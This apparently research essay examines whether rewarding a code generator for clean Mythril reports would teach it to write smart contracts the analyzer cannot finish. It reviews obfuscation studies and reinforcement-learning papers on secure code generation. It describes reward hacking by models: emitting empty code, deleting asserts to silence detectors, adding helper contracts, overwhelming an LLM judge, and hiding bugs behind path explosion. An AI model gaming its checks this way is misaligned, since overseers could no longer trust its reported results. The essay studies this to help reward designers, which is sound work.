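Mythril flagged 576 bots, with ten minutes to analyze each. When the researchers ran the example attacks it generated, only 83 reached the suspicious call. SKANF had also found 64 of those 83. The comparison favors SKANF, because Mythril looks for calls whose destination the attacker can choose, while many thefts go through a fixed token contract.

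Real attacks are a fairer test. The researchers found 104 attacks that had taken about $2.76 million from 36 bots. SKANF flagged 27 of these bots and Mythril flagged none. Only 14 of the 36 were obfuscated, so obfuscation can't explain why Mythril missed the other 22.

### Multiplying the paths at almost no cost

The clearest measurements come from ordinary software. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to protect programs from attackers who use symbolic execution to work out what the code does. The method increases the number of paths, whereas most earlier protections tried to make the formulas harder for the solver, with effects that are difficult to predict.

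Their method relies on a difference between running a program and analyzing it. A normal run follows a single path, so it pays for each added decision once. Symbolic execution has to consider every combination of outcomes. If every original path passes through k independent additions, and each addition creates at least θ possible paths, the total number of paths grows by a factor of at least

θ^k

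while the running time grows only in proportion to k. The additions have to be independent for this to work, like the ten conditions that each test a separate input.

The researchers tested this on 46 small C programs of 11 to 24 lines and 7 larger ones of 101 to 934 lines, including hash functions and encryption code. The symbolic executor KLEE could explore every path of an unprotected program in 2.3 seconds on average for the small programs and 8 seconds for the larger ones. They compared their method with virtualization, which translates a program into instructions for a made-up machine and adds an interpreter to run them:

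| Protection | Small programs unfinished after 3 hours | Larger programs unfinished after 24 hours | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of virtualization | 0 of 46 | 0 of 7 | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Three layers of virtualization | 5 of 46 | 1 of 7 | 362 to 1,600 times |
| Strongest path protection | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 | 1.1 to 1.3 times |

The strongest path protection used only five additions and didn't noticeably increase the size of the program, but it could multiply the number of paths by up to 2^40, or about a trillion. Tests with two other symbolic executors gave similar results, and one of them used Z3, the same solver as Mythril.

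KLEE could usually analyze virtualized code, even though such code looks bizarre to a human reader. *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, an earlier study of 5,000 C programs, also found that virtualization and many other common obfuscation methods offer little protection against symbolic execution.

Some of those methods might still matter for a reward. Rearranging the control flow and rewriting the arithmetic slowed KLEE by at most a factor of 10, which Ollivier and colleagues call "far from critical". That is true for an attacker with a day to spare, but with a limit of 60 seconds per contract, a tenfold slowdown prevents a 10-second analysis from finishing.

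An analysis can find a bug or a secret input before it has explored every path. A weaker path protection stopped KLEE from finishing its exploration of all paths in 18 of the 46 small programs, but it stopped KLEE from finding one secret input in only 2 of 15 programs. The strongest protection stopped KLEE from finding the secret in all 15. Finding a bug is more like finding the secret than exploring every path, because one path is enough.

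Mythril could respond differently from KLEE because it also cuts off paths at fixed bounds. It might finish a protected contract quickly and leave most of it unexplored, in which case the designer wouldn't even see a long running time.

### Can a language model undo the disguise?

If language models could turn obfuscated code back into simple code, a designer could simplify each contract before analyzing it. Feng and Saha applied four kinds of obfuscation to 170 C programs, producing 680 variants, and trained three language models to recover the originals. They trained each model once on the code alone and once on the code plus KLEE output, such as path conditions and example inputs. The KLEE output helped the models write code that compiled and behaved like the original, and GPT-4.1-mini did best overall.

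The results are weak evidence about the contracts that would cause trouble here. Feng and Saha removed a significant number of programs from the test because they caused path explosion in KLEE. They also ran KLEE on the original programs, which a designer wouldn't have if the generator had written complicated code from the start. And a simplified contract is only useful if it keeps the original's bugs. If the language model fixed one without anyone noticing, Mythril would give the simplified contract a clean report even though the contract to be published still had the bug.

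### Gas, size and the compiler

Gas fees make needless computation expensive on Ethereum. BiAn's obfuscation increased estimated gas use by about 82%, even after its developers had worked to reduce it. In *Flexible Software Protection*, Van den Broeck, Coppens and De Sutter (2020) protected ordinary software by reusing the program's own data structures. This protection resisted analysis well, but it added so much overhead that they recommend it only for small, sensitive pieces of code.

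However, the clean-report reward doesn't measure gas, so extra gas use affects training only if the designer adds it to the tests or the score. Even then, the penalty would be small for code like the strongest path protection if its 10% to 30% overhead in C carried over to contracts. No one seems to have measured the overhead in contracts.

Penalizing gas use could also make contracts less safe. Yang and colleagues estimate that a bot uses 449 gas to verify properly that a call comes from a genuine exchange contract. The insecure `tx.origin` check uses about 8. The penalty would therefore reward a generator for using the insecure check or leaving the check out.

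The 24-kilobyte limit on contract size rules out some of the bulkier methods. Three layers of virtualization made the C programs three to four times as large, and the same growth would put many contracts over the limit. The limit does little to stop path-multiplying code, which takes up hardly any space.

The generator writes Solidity, which the compiler turns into bytecode. Solidity has no direct way to write the kind of jump that hid the Destroyer Inu bug, so programmers who want one usually write low-level code. Obfuscators that edit bytecode directly don't have this restriction, but they can break the contract. Yang and colleagues rejected one such tool because it couldn't guarantee that users could still deploy the result.

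Compilers can also remove complexity that doesn't affect a program's output. In the 2019 study, two C compilers removed some of the added decisions when they depended on fake inputs. They couldn't remove decisions that used the program's real inputs and affected its results, except for one simple version that a compiler recognized. A contract that needs many independent decisions to do its job would keep them all, and a generator can write such decisions in plain Solidity.

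## Which code generators have been trained on analyzer reports?

Nobody seems to have published a paper, thesis or code project that trains a language model on Mythril's reports to write or repair contracts, though a company may have trained one privately. Several groups have built rewards from faster, simpler analyzers, and two have used symbolic execution to test programs during training.

Reinforcement learning for contracts doesn't always involve a security check. *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Gas-Efficient Financial Derivatives Contracts* (2025) trains an agent to assemble snippets from a library into Solidity contracts that work and use little gas.

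### SmartCoder-R1

In *SmartCoder-R1: Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using the published reward most similar to the clean-report reward. The software engineering conference FSE lists the paper among its research papers for 2026.

The model receives an unfinished contract and a description of the missing function. It writes out its reasoning and then the function. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

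1. The model learned to predict the next piece of text in 186,397 contracts and 100,000 samples of other code, mathematics and prose.
2. It imitated 7,998 worked examples, which another language model had drafted and security experts had checked.
3. It went through reinforcement learning on a separate set of 1,691 examples, about 70% of them for training and the rest for evaluation. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt.

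The reward in the third stage was

R = 0.3 · compiles + 0.5 · secure + 0.2 · well formatted

Each term is 1 or 0. The format term is 1 only if the answer gives at least three steps of reasoning followed by the code. For the security term, regular expressions (text patterns) and static analysis scripts search the answer for known mistakes, such as a withdrawal function that pays before it updates the balance. Yu and colleagues deliberately made these checks oversensitive because they preferred false alarms to missed bugs.

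Text patterns don't follow paths through a program, so path explosion can't stop them. SmartCoder-R1 therefore can't tell us whether a generator would learn to write contracts that Mythril can't finish. But its reward has a similar gap for code that doesn't compile. The paper doesn't say whether the security check runs on such code. If it does, the scores are:

| Well-formatted answer | Reward |
|---|---|
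| Compiles, nothing flagged | 1.0 |
| Doesn't compile, nothing flagged | 0.7 |
| Compiles, possible bug flagged | 0.5 |

Broken code without a suspicious pattern would then outscore working code with one.

### Did the security reward work?

Yu and colleagues tested the model on 756 functions from 289 deployed contracts. The versions with some of the training left out help to separate the effects of the three stages:

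| Model | Compiles | Vulnerable, among outputs that compile | Compiles, secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.13% | 30.82% | 30.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.39% | 32.29% | 34.66% |
| SmartCoder-R1 | 87.70% | 8.60% | 50.53% |
| without reinforcement learning | 84.26% | 18.68% | 24.21% |
| without worked examples | 67.86% | 27.10% | 32.67% |
| with reinforcement learning only | 24.60% | 9.68% | 14.55% |

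Reinforcement learning cut the vulnerability rate by more than half and doubled the share of fully correct output. The full model also compiled slightly more often, so it evidently didn't start producing more broken code.

The version trained only with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Its code compiled in only 25% of cases, as one might expect if the reward gave broken code 0.7. But without further training, Qwen's 3-billion-parameter coding model produced code that compiled in 13% of cases and its 14-billion-parameter one in 51%, so 25% may be typical of a 7-billion-parameter model.

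Yu and colleagues measured the vulnerability rates separately from the reward's own checks, which makes the rates more credible. They ran Slither on all the code that compiled, and experts reviewed a sample of 100 snippets by hand. The sample favored snippets with high-severity warnings, then those with medium-severity ones, so the experts could correct Slither's false alarms but had little chance of finding bugs in code without warnings. Yu and colleagues call the final rate "calibrated" but don't give the calculation.

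There are other reasons to treat the 8.60% with some caution. It corresponds to 57 vulnerable functions among the 663 that compiled, but the paper's breakdown of the remaining bugs counts 83 vulnerable outputs, which would be 12.5%. The choice of weights also had a large effect. Yu and colleagues tried six other combinations, with security weights from 0.1 to 0.7, and their vulnerability rates ranged from 13.91% to 19.14%. The average was about 16%, only a little better than the 18.68% without reinforcement learning. The paper gives one result per combination, so the low rate with the chosen weights may be partly due to luck.

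The share of outputs that compiled and passed all their tests rose from 33% to 54% with reinforcement learning, which is also hard to explain because the reward doesn't test what the code does.

One of the paper's case studies suggests that the model may have learned some security rules without learning what they are for. The task was to write a function that gives up ownership of a contract. Yu and colleagues credit SmartCoder-R1 with guarding against reentrancy because its code logs the event before changing the owner. But this function has no reason to make an external call, so neither order allows reentrancy.

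### Models that look safe because their code doesn't work

Yu and colleagues point out that some small models have misleadingly low vulnerability rates because the rate excludes output that doesn't compile, which is much of these models' output. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a vulnerability rate of 12%, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1, but only 22% of its output compiles, and only 5% is also secure and correct.

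Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, have a clearer example of the same problem. They gave programming puzzles to three language models and checked the answers mainly with Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. The model that wrote the least valid code came out as the cleanest:

| Model | Valid Python | Clean | Flagged, among valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 96.3% | about 4.4% |
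| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 99.5% | about 1.0% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 99.7% | about 1.5% |

The last column assumes that the checks flagged only valid programs. On that measure, StarCoder2 is no longer the cleanest.

Sijwali and Saha then trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, with a reward that gave a weight of 0.6 to working code and 0.4 to security. To help a weak model get started, the first part included partial credit for valid syntax, for running without an error and for printing something. They compared four versions on 20 puzzles each:

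| Version | Valid Python | Clean under Bandit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-simple | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-fresh | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 |
| PPO-continue | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.41 |

Every output received the full security score, including the 17 from PPO-simple that weren't valid Python. The paper doesn't state a rule for code that Bandit can't parse, but its results imply that such code counted as secure. Counting it as secure is the same mistake as giving a full security score to a contract that Mythril couldn't analyze.

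Nearly all of the average reward came from the security term. The averages apparently count only the tests that the programs passed, because they are too low to include the partial credit. If the outputs during training were equally clean, the model learned nothing from the security term.

Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the term didn't distinguish between the versions and say that Bandit had no findings in this small evaluation. Programming puzzles may well give a model few opportunities to write insecure code. The number of valid programs fell from 9 to 3 in one version, but with only 20 puzzles this could be chance.

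### How two projects dealt with empty programs

In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded only the absence of alarms, and the model began to write empty code or only comments.

REAL addresses this by adding a second reward for the share of unit tests the program passes. The quality reward is 1 if a detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, like the clean-report reward. REAL averages the two rewards, but gives −1 instead if the program doesn't run.

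The detector for security bugs traces whether unchecked user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. Like the checks for SmartCoder-R1, it tends to raise false alarms. It ignores some details of how functions call one another, which Yao and colleagues consider acceptable because the generated programs are usually short and self-contained.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. REAL beat the other methods on combined quality and correctness in nearly every security test, although imitating safe examples worked slightly better for the smallest model on one benchmark. But they measured quality with the same kind of detector that had supplied the reward, so a model that learned to write vulnerabilities the detector misses would still have received a higher quality score.

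The average also gives useless code some reward. A program that runs, fails every test and raises no alarm earns 0.5, as much as one that passes every test and has a vulnerability.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) decided against using conventional analyzers. They argue that such tools cover too few kinds of bugs and are too slow to score thousands of programs at each training step. Many also need complete, compilable code, but a generator often writes a single function.

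Their system, SecCoderX, uses an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The researchers trained it on known vulnerabilities, and they give it the type of vulnerability to look for in each program. On average across four benchmarks, the judge catches 81% of the vulnerable code, and 59% of its alarms are correct. About a fifth of vulnerable programs would therefore earn the same security reward as safe ones.

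Wu and colleagues had no unit tests for most of their 24,000 prompts. Instead, they compared each program with the one that the model had written for the same prompt before training. The reward is

R = format + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

Here v is 2 if the judge finds the program safe and 0 otherwise. The length score l is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, and it drops to −2 for much larger changes. The last value, s, measures how similar the structure of the two programs is, from 0 to 1. With correct formatting, which adds 1, some typical rewards are:

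| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Judged safe, similar length, same structure | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 · 1 · 2 = 8 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Empty, judged safe | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 · (−2) · 1 = −3 |

The formula multiplies security by length, so an empty program scores lower than a vulnerable one. A plain sum would give the empty program 1, only slightly below the vulnerable program's 2.

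SecCoderX raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's output that was safe from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the model's average functionality score fell slightly, from 57.3% to 56.3%. The safety gain is modest, but Wu and colleagues measured it with two benchmarks' own checkers instead of their judge, so it is better evidence than an improvement on the training reward.

They also tested ProSec, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer safe programs over vulnerable ones. On one benchmark, it increased CodeLlama-7B's safety rate from 64% to 77%, but the model's functionality score fell from 36% to 14%.

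### Symbolic execution as a source of tests

In *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*, Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025) used symbolic execution one step earlier in the process. They trained models to solve Python puzzles from a public collection in which 2,012 of the 5,000 training problems had only one test. With one test, a program can only pass or fail, which provides little information about its quality.

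The researchers ran CrossHair, a symbolic executor for Python, on the correct solutions that came with the puzzles. They used the inputs it found for different paths as new tests, which raised the average number of tests per problem from 5.16 to 7.22 (the paper labels these figures as medians, but the labels seem to be swapped).

The generator then wrote 100 programs for each of the 2,402 problems that suited CrossHair. The researchers trained a second model, the critic, on the test results to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. They used the critic's predictions as the reward.

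The new tests improved the best critic's accuracy from 31% to 42.5% but barely helped the generator. At least one of the generator's five attempts passed all the tests on 4.37% of the 2,500 test problems, up from 4.23%, a gain of about 3 or 4 problems.

This setup protects the reward from hard-to-analyze output because CrossHair analyzes only the reference solutions. The generator's programs can't affect how long CrossHair takes or which paths it covers. If CrossHair times out on a reference solution, the problem gets fewer tests, but every program for that problem has to pass the same ones. The drawback for contracts is that the tests may miss a path that exists only in the generator's faulty version, because they come from a correct solution.

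*CoTran* (2023) comes closer to using symbolic execution as a direct reward. It trains a model to translate programs from one language to another, using feedback from a compiler and from a solver based on symbolic execution. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the solver's feedback as tests of whether the translation behaves like the original. Such tests need an original program to compare with, and someone who asks for a new savings contract usually has only a description.

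### Revising until the analyzer is silent

A language model can also use an analyzer's report without being trained on it. In *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a contract and a second revises it. After each revision, the system runs the contract's tests and Slither, and the second agent tries to fix whatever they report.

The loop ends when all tests pass and no critical alarms remain, or after 50 rounds. It also stops early if the share of passed tests doesn't improve for two rounds or if the feedback hardly changes. The system keeps the best version from any round.

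With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SolAgent passed 64% of 1,188 tests, compared with 26% for the same model in a single attempt. Most of this improvement came from the compiler and test feedback, since the figure fell back to 26% without it.

Slither's feedback had a smaller effect. On the 73 contract files that compiled both with and without it, Slither reported 236 problems when the agent had received its reports and 273 when it hadn't. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.1, and with GPT-5-Mini the version without Slither's feedback had slightly fewer problems. Chen and colleagues also use Slither to count the problems, so these figures would miss any bug that the agent had hidden from Slither rather than fixed.

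GPT-5-Mini seemed to do even better on its own. Its single attempts had 57% fewer reported problems than the human-written versions of the same files, compared with 40% fewer for SolAgent. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to how few files compiled, 26 instead of 73. They also note that code with fewer alarms often fails its tests, and a contract with missing features has fewer places for a bug.

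SolAgent's contracts were more complex than those written in a single attempt. With Claude, the average cyclomatic complexity (decision points plus one) was 22 per file, up from 14. The researchers attribute the increase to more complete features and better error handling, which is plausible because many more tests passed. Slither handles such code well, but if Mythril replaced it, the same improvements could make the contracts harder to analyze.

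In the final part of the project, Chen and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate the agents' work, using only the work that had led to "fully verified and secure contracts". This filtering works much like a reward of 1 or 0, because the model learns only from contracts that passed the checks. If an analyzer failed without raising an alarm, the contract could end up among the training examples.

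The test of this training was too small to conclude much from. The share of test files that compiled rose from 5.88% to 17.65%, which is consistent with an increase from 1 to 3 files out of 17.

### How the systems score a failed analysis

An analysis can fail because the generated code is invalid or because the analyzer crashes or runs out of time. Most of the systems have at least a partial rule for invalid code, but none of their published descriptions gives one for the analyzer's own failures:

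| System | Analyzer | Invalid code | Analyzer crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCoder-R1 | Text patterns and scripts | Loses 0.3; security score not explained | No rule given |
| REAL | Static detectors | Scores −1 if it doesn't run | No rule given |
| SecureCodeRL | Bandit | Counted as secure in the evaluation | No rule given |
| SecCoderX | Language model | No separate rule | No rule given |
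| SolAgent | Slither | Compiler errors go back to the agent | No rule given |
| Sakharova and colleagues | CrossHair, on reference solutions | Labeled as a compile error | No rule given |

Leaving out this rule probably did little harm in most of these projects, because text patterns and simple static analyzers finish quickly on short programs, so missing results should be rare. A designer using Mythril can't assume that missing results will be rare, since up to 40% of runs hit the time limit in the studies of known bugs.

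The wider literature doesn't fill the gap either. Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published up to December 2025. They warn against weighted sums in which other scores can make up for a failed check. The 0.7 for broken code in SmartCoder-R1's formula would be an example. They also propose a standard for reporting rewards, under which researchers explain how they combine scores and check whether the reward tracks real success. The standard doesn't cover how they score an analysis that never finished, so two teams could both follow it and report the same formula even if one gave timeouts full marks and the other gave them zero.

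## Would the reward favor code that the analyzer cannot finish?

Nobody has published a test of this with Mythril, so for now the case rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Unfinished analysis scores as clean.
2. The generator sometimes writes contracts that cause it.
3. Such contracts earn more on average than plainly written ones.
4. No other part of the reward cancels the gain.
5. Training spreads the trait to contracts for other prompts.

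If all five conditions hold, the generator should drift toward code that Mythril can't finish analyzing. The first holds for the clean-report reward, with one qualification. The others depend on the prompts, the settings and the generator.

### Would a generator ever write such a contract?

An empty issue list earns a reward of 1 even if Mythril timed out, but designers could score timeouts differently. The coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), for example, gives zero reward when grading exceeds its time limit.

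However, a contract earns the reward only if Mythril's list of issues is empty when the run stops. A single low-severity warning about an external call is enough to lose it, and Mythril's breadth-first search tends to reach shallow problems early. Complicated code therefore helps only if it delays everything Mythril would otherwise report, including false alarms, past the end of the run.

The second premise matters because training can only reinforce what the generator writes. The best evidence against it comes from *Beyond Code Similarity* (Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2025), in which four language models wrote 500 functions from the documentation of real contracts. The models' functions were consistently simpler than the human originals and used less gas.

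However, the originals averaged only about eight lines, and the researchers had the model pick its most likely output each time. Training needs varied samples, so it would turn up more unusual code. It also doesn't need much unusual code. If 1% of contracts time out with an empty list, a run with 1,000 prompts and eight contracts per prompt produces about 80 such contracts.

Ordinary code can also leave the analysis unfinished. In a token sale, the owner opens the sale, someone buys, the owner closes it, and the buyer claims a refund. A bug in the refund takes four calls to reach, but Mythril explores only two by default. A reentrancy lock in transient storage may stop the analysis even sooner. The second premise is therefore close to certain for unfinished analysis in general, but less certain for timeouts.

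### Eight contracts for one prompt

Suppose the generator writes eight savings contracts that all pass their tests. Five of them are vulnerable, and Mythril runs out of time on two of those:

| Contracts | Mythril's result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 safe | Finishes, no issues | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 vulnerable | Reports a bug | 0 | −1.29 |
| 2 vulnerable | Times out, no issues | 1 | +0.77 |

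The advantages in the table follow GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 · 0.375) = 0.484. A reward of 1 gives (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and a reward of 0 gives (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29.

Training reinforces the two contracts with hidden bugs exactly as much as the safe ones. The hidden bugs also reduce the safe contracts' advantage, which would have been +1.29 if Mythril had caught all five vulnerable contracts.

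In real training, sometimes every program in a group that passes the tests is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with GRPO in groups of eight programs, using tests that accept some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed a separate, much larger set of tests.

Still, the reward in this example favors the timed-out contracts only over the flagged ones. It treats them the same as the safe ones. If training simply removed the flagged contracts and kept the others in proportion, the generator would change as follows:

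| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.625 | 1 |
| Vulnerable contracts | 62.5% | 40% |
| Contracts Mythril can't finish | 25% | 40% |

The generator's contracts would become both safer and harder to analyze. Learning would stop once every contract scored 1. The designer would see a perfect reward, even though 40% of the contracts still had a bug.

### When complicated code earns more

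If t is the chance that a contract compiles and passes its tests, and a is the chance that Mythril then reports at least one issue, the average reward is

t · (1 − a)

Some made-up figures show how the third premise can hold for one generator and fail for another:

| Style | Passes tests | Flagged by Mythril | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code, weak generator | 90% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Plain code, strong generator | 90% | 5% | 0.86 |
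| Complicated code | 80% | 15% | 0.68 |

Writing complicated code increases the weak generator's reward but not the strong one's. With these figures, the two styles get equal reward when Mythril flags about 24% of the plain contracts. If plain, safe code already gets the full reward, complicated code can't improve on it and is more likely to fail a test. A generator that learns to write safe contracts early may therefore never start writing complicated code.

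False alarms can keep plain code from earning the full reward. In the reentrancy test with 23 safe contracts, Mythril flagged 21, so plain code of that kind would average at most 0.09. Hiding a withdrawal function from Mythril would then increase the reward even if the function were safe.

The share of Mythril's alarms that are false varies a lot by type of bug. In *Generative Large Language Model usage in Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2025), at most a fifth of Mythril's alarms were correct in four of eight bug classes, but more than 80% were correct in three others. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) describes a manual check of 127 issues reported by an early version of Mythril, of which only one was a true positive.

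Hard specifications leave fewer safe contracts in each group, so a lone success receives a larger advantage. If Mythril flags seven contracts and times out on the eighth, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The timed-out contract then has an advantage of +2.65, more than three times as large as in the first example.

Extra feature requests can make a specification hard in this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, added such requests to tasks that language models had solved securely. Secure solutions still existed, but in 82% to 86% of cases the models produced working code with a vulnerability. The researchers designed the requests to cause this, so the rate should be lower for ordinary specifications. If a specification is so hard that Mythril flags all eight contracts, the pressure disappears because the contracts all score the same again.

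**Short timeouts** would make the generator encounter timeouts more often, but they would also reduce the advantage of complicated code, because plain code would time out too. Di Angelo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an analyzer's settings strongly affect its results, especially with less than 30 minutes per contract. In the 2025 comparison, Mythril took about 430 seconds on average, so a 60-second limit would cut off many ordinary contracts. The reward should favor complicated code most when the limit is long enough for Mythril to find the bugs in plain contracts but too short for the complicated ones.

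### What might cancel the gain

Functional tests finish quickly even if a contract has a trillion paths, because each call follows only one. The table above still gives complicated code a lower pass rate because mistakes are easier to make in it. This penalty shrinks as the generator gets better at programming.

**A penalty for drifting from the starting model** is a common safeguard in this kind of training. In the ideal solution with such a penalty, the new probability of each contract is proportional to

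old probability · e^(R/β)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the odds between two equally rewarded outputs never change under this formula. In the group of eight, safe contracts would outnumber timed-out ones by 3 to 2 whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the share of timed-out contracts would rise from 25% to 33% instead of 40%.

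The penalty works best if such contracts are rare to begin with, because it keeps any output from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 1, a share of 1% could grow to at most 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the limit offers no protection. Many training runs use a weak penalty, and Zhang's used none.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, without separate information about which outputs are correct, no adjustment to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors and also rule out losing correct outputs. This limit applies to a drift penalty too, because the penalty uses only the generator and the checker's verdicts.

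Length limits stop a generator from padding its contracts, but they don't stop path explosion. For example, the strongest path protection for C programs needed only five small additions. A tight limit might also lead the generator to drop safety checks to save space.

The readable style of generated code is a better reason for optimism. Generators learn from code that people wrote to be read, so at first they produce few bizarre contracts. But the clean-report reward gives no credit for readability, and ordinary-looking code can still have too many paths for the analyzer to finish, like the function with ten independent conditions.

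A different objection is that training works despite errors in the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker whose verdicts are randomly wrong. According to Li, Pandey and Chen's summary of the result, these errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one.

The group of eight meets this condition, since all three safe contracts earned a 1 but only two of the five vulnerable ones did. However, in the model, every wrong output has the same chance of earning a 1. In the example, two of the vulnerable contracts earn it because of how their code is written, and the generator can learn to write more like them.

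### From one contract to a habit

The fifth premise is plausible because the generator uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes one savings contract more likely also changes how the generator writes auctions and tokens.

Suppose the safe contracts in the group of eight average 10 branches, the flagged ones 12 and the timed-out ones 22. The rewarded contracts then average

(3 · 10 + 2 · 22) / 5 = 14.8 branches

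That is more branches than the flagged contracts have. An update that could change only the number of branches would therefore increase it, even though the safe contracts are the simplest. The timed-out contracts would then become more likely relative to the safe ones, which can't happen if training only filters out what Mythril flags. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for accepted errors to become more likely relative to correct outputs, and for a single trait it reduces to the comparison with the flagged contracts above.

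If the flagged contracts averaged 16 branches, the update would instead favor simpler code. This is quite possible, because a longer contract has more places for Mythril to flag.

A trait also has to pay off across many prompts. If complicated contracts earn a reward with probability u, and the generator's contracts as a whole earn one with probability V, the average advantage of a complicated contract (before dividing by the standard deviation) is

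u · (1 − V) + (1 − u) · (0 − V) = u − V

In the made-up table, complicated code earns an average reward of 0.68. Training would reinforce it while the generator's overall average is below 0.68 and discourage it once the average rises above that. The generator could therefore write more complicated code early in training and less later, if it also learns to write safe code.

Li, Pandey and Chen derive a similar threshold for a simplified model. They tested the idea on a tiny network that learned multiplication, where shared parameters suppressed a wrong answer that was accepted on few prompts and could amplify one that was accepted on most. Overloading Mythril looks more like the widely accepted answer, because the time limit is the same for every contract. A bug that Mythril misses because of one unusual feature of a savings contract looks more like the rarely accepted one.

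None of this requires the generator to have information about Mythril or any intent to deceive. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a model needs only repeated feedback from the reward, not access to the checker's code. In *Gaia2* (2026), for instance, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code that overwhelmed the language model judging its work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes models that learned to pad their explanations. Information about Mythril would speed up the process, though. A generator exposed to a description of Mythril's transaction bound could hide a bug behind a third call on its first attempt.

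### Picking the best of several contracts

A developer can produce the same tilt without any training by having the generator write n contracts and keeping one with a clean report. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that this produces a correct result:

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts an output, and a is now the chance that the output is both accepted and correct. In the example, s = 5/8 and a = 3/8:

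| Contracts written | Developer keeps a safe one | Developer keeps a vulnerable one | No clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.04% |

Writing more contracts makes a clean report almost certain, but the chance of getting a safe contract never exceeds a / s = 60%. Training reached the same 60% by removing the flagged contracts.

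The ceiling is much lower for hard prompts. If 2% of contracts are safe and 6% are vulnerable but time out, three-quarters of the clean reports are for vulnerable contracts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a success after many attempts was more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same for mathematics.

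Even a modest error rate in a checker can substantially lower accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model scored 77% on school math problems when a perfect checker chose among 32 answers. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered the score to 53%.

Selecting contracts does not change the generator, so the bias toward code the analyzer cannot finish ends when the developer stops selecting. The bias becomes lasting if someone trains a model on the selected contracts, as the SolAgent project did with work that had passed its checks.

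### Shortcuts that may be easier to find

Writing a contract that passes its tests but that Mythril cannot finish analyzing takes some skill, so a generator might first find a simpler way to get an empty list of issues.

Leaving code out is probably the easiest approach. Salzano and colleagues found that the models' functions were often simpler because they lacked checks. In one example, the original function rejects zero and unchanged amounts, stores the new amount and then updates the contract's prices. ChatGPT's version omits the check for an unchanged amount and the price update. Nothing about the missing update would trigger a Mythril warning, so only a test could catch it.

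A generator may just as easily silence one detector, for example by deleting an `assert` that triggers an alarm and leaving the faulty calculation in place. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that when models could see the analyzer's report and a warning contradicted the task, they usually followed the warning and broke the program.

Adding a second contract might be the most effective way to raise the reward, because a harmless helper contract at the end of the compiler's output could give the whole file a clean report.

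The generator can raise its reward with these shortcuts or with complicated code, and training will at first most strongly reinforce whichever it already uses most often. If adding a helper contract soon earned every file a 1, the reward would no longer favor code that Mythril can't finish. It would favor such code again if a designer closed that gap by naming the contract to analyze.

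## What happens when models are trained against flawed checkers?

Several groups have trained language models against checkers with known flaws. None of these checkers was a symbolic executor, but the experiments show which flaws a model learns to exploit and which mostly slow it down.

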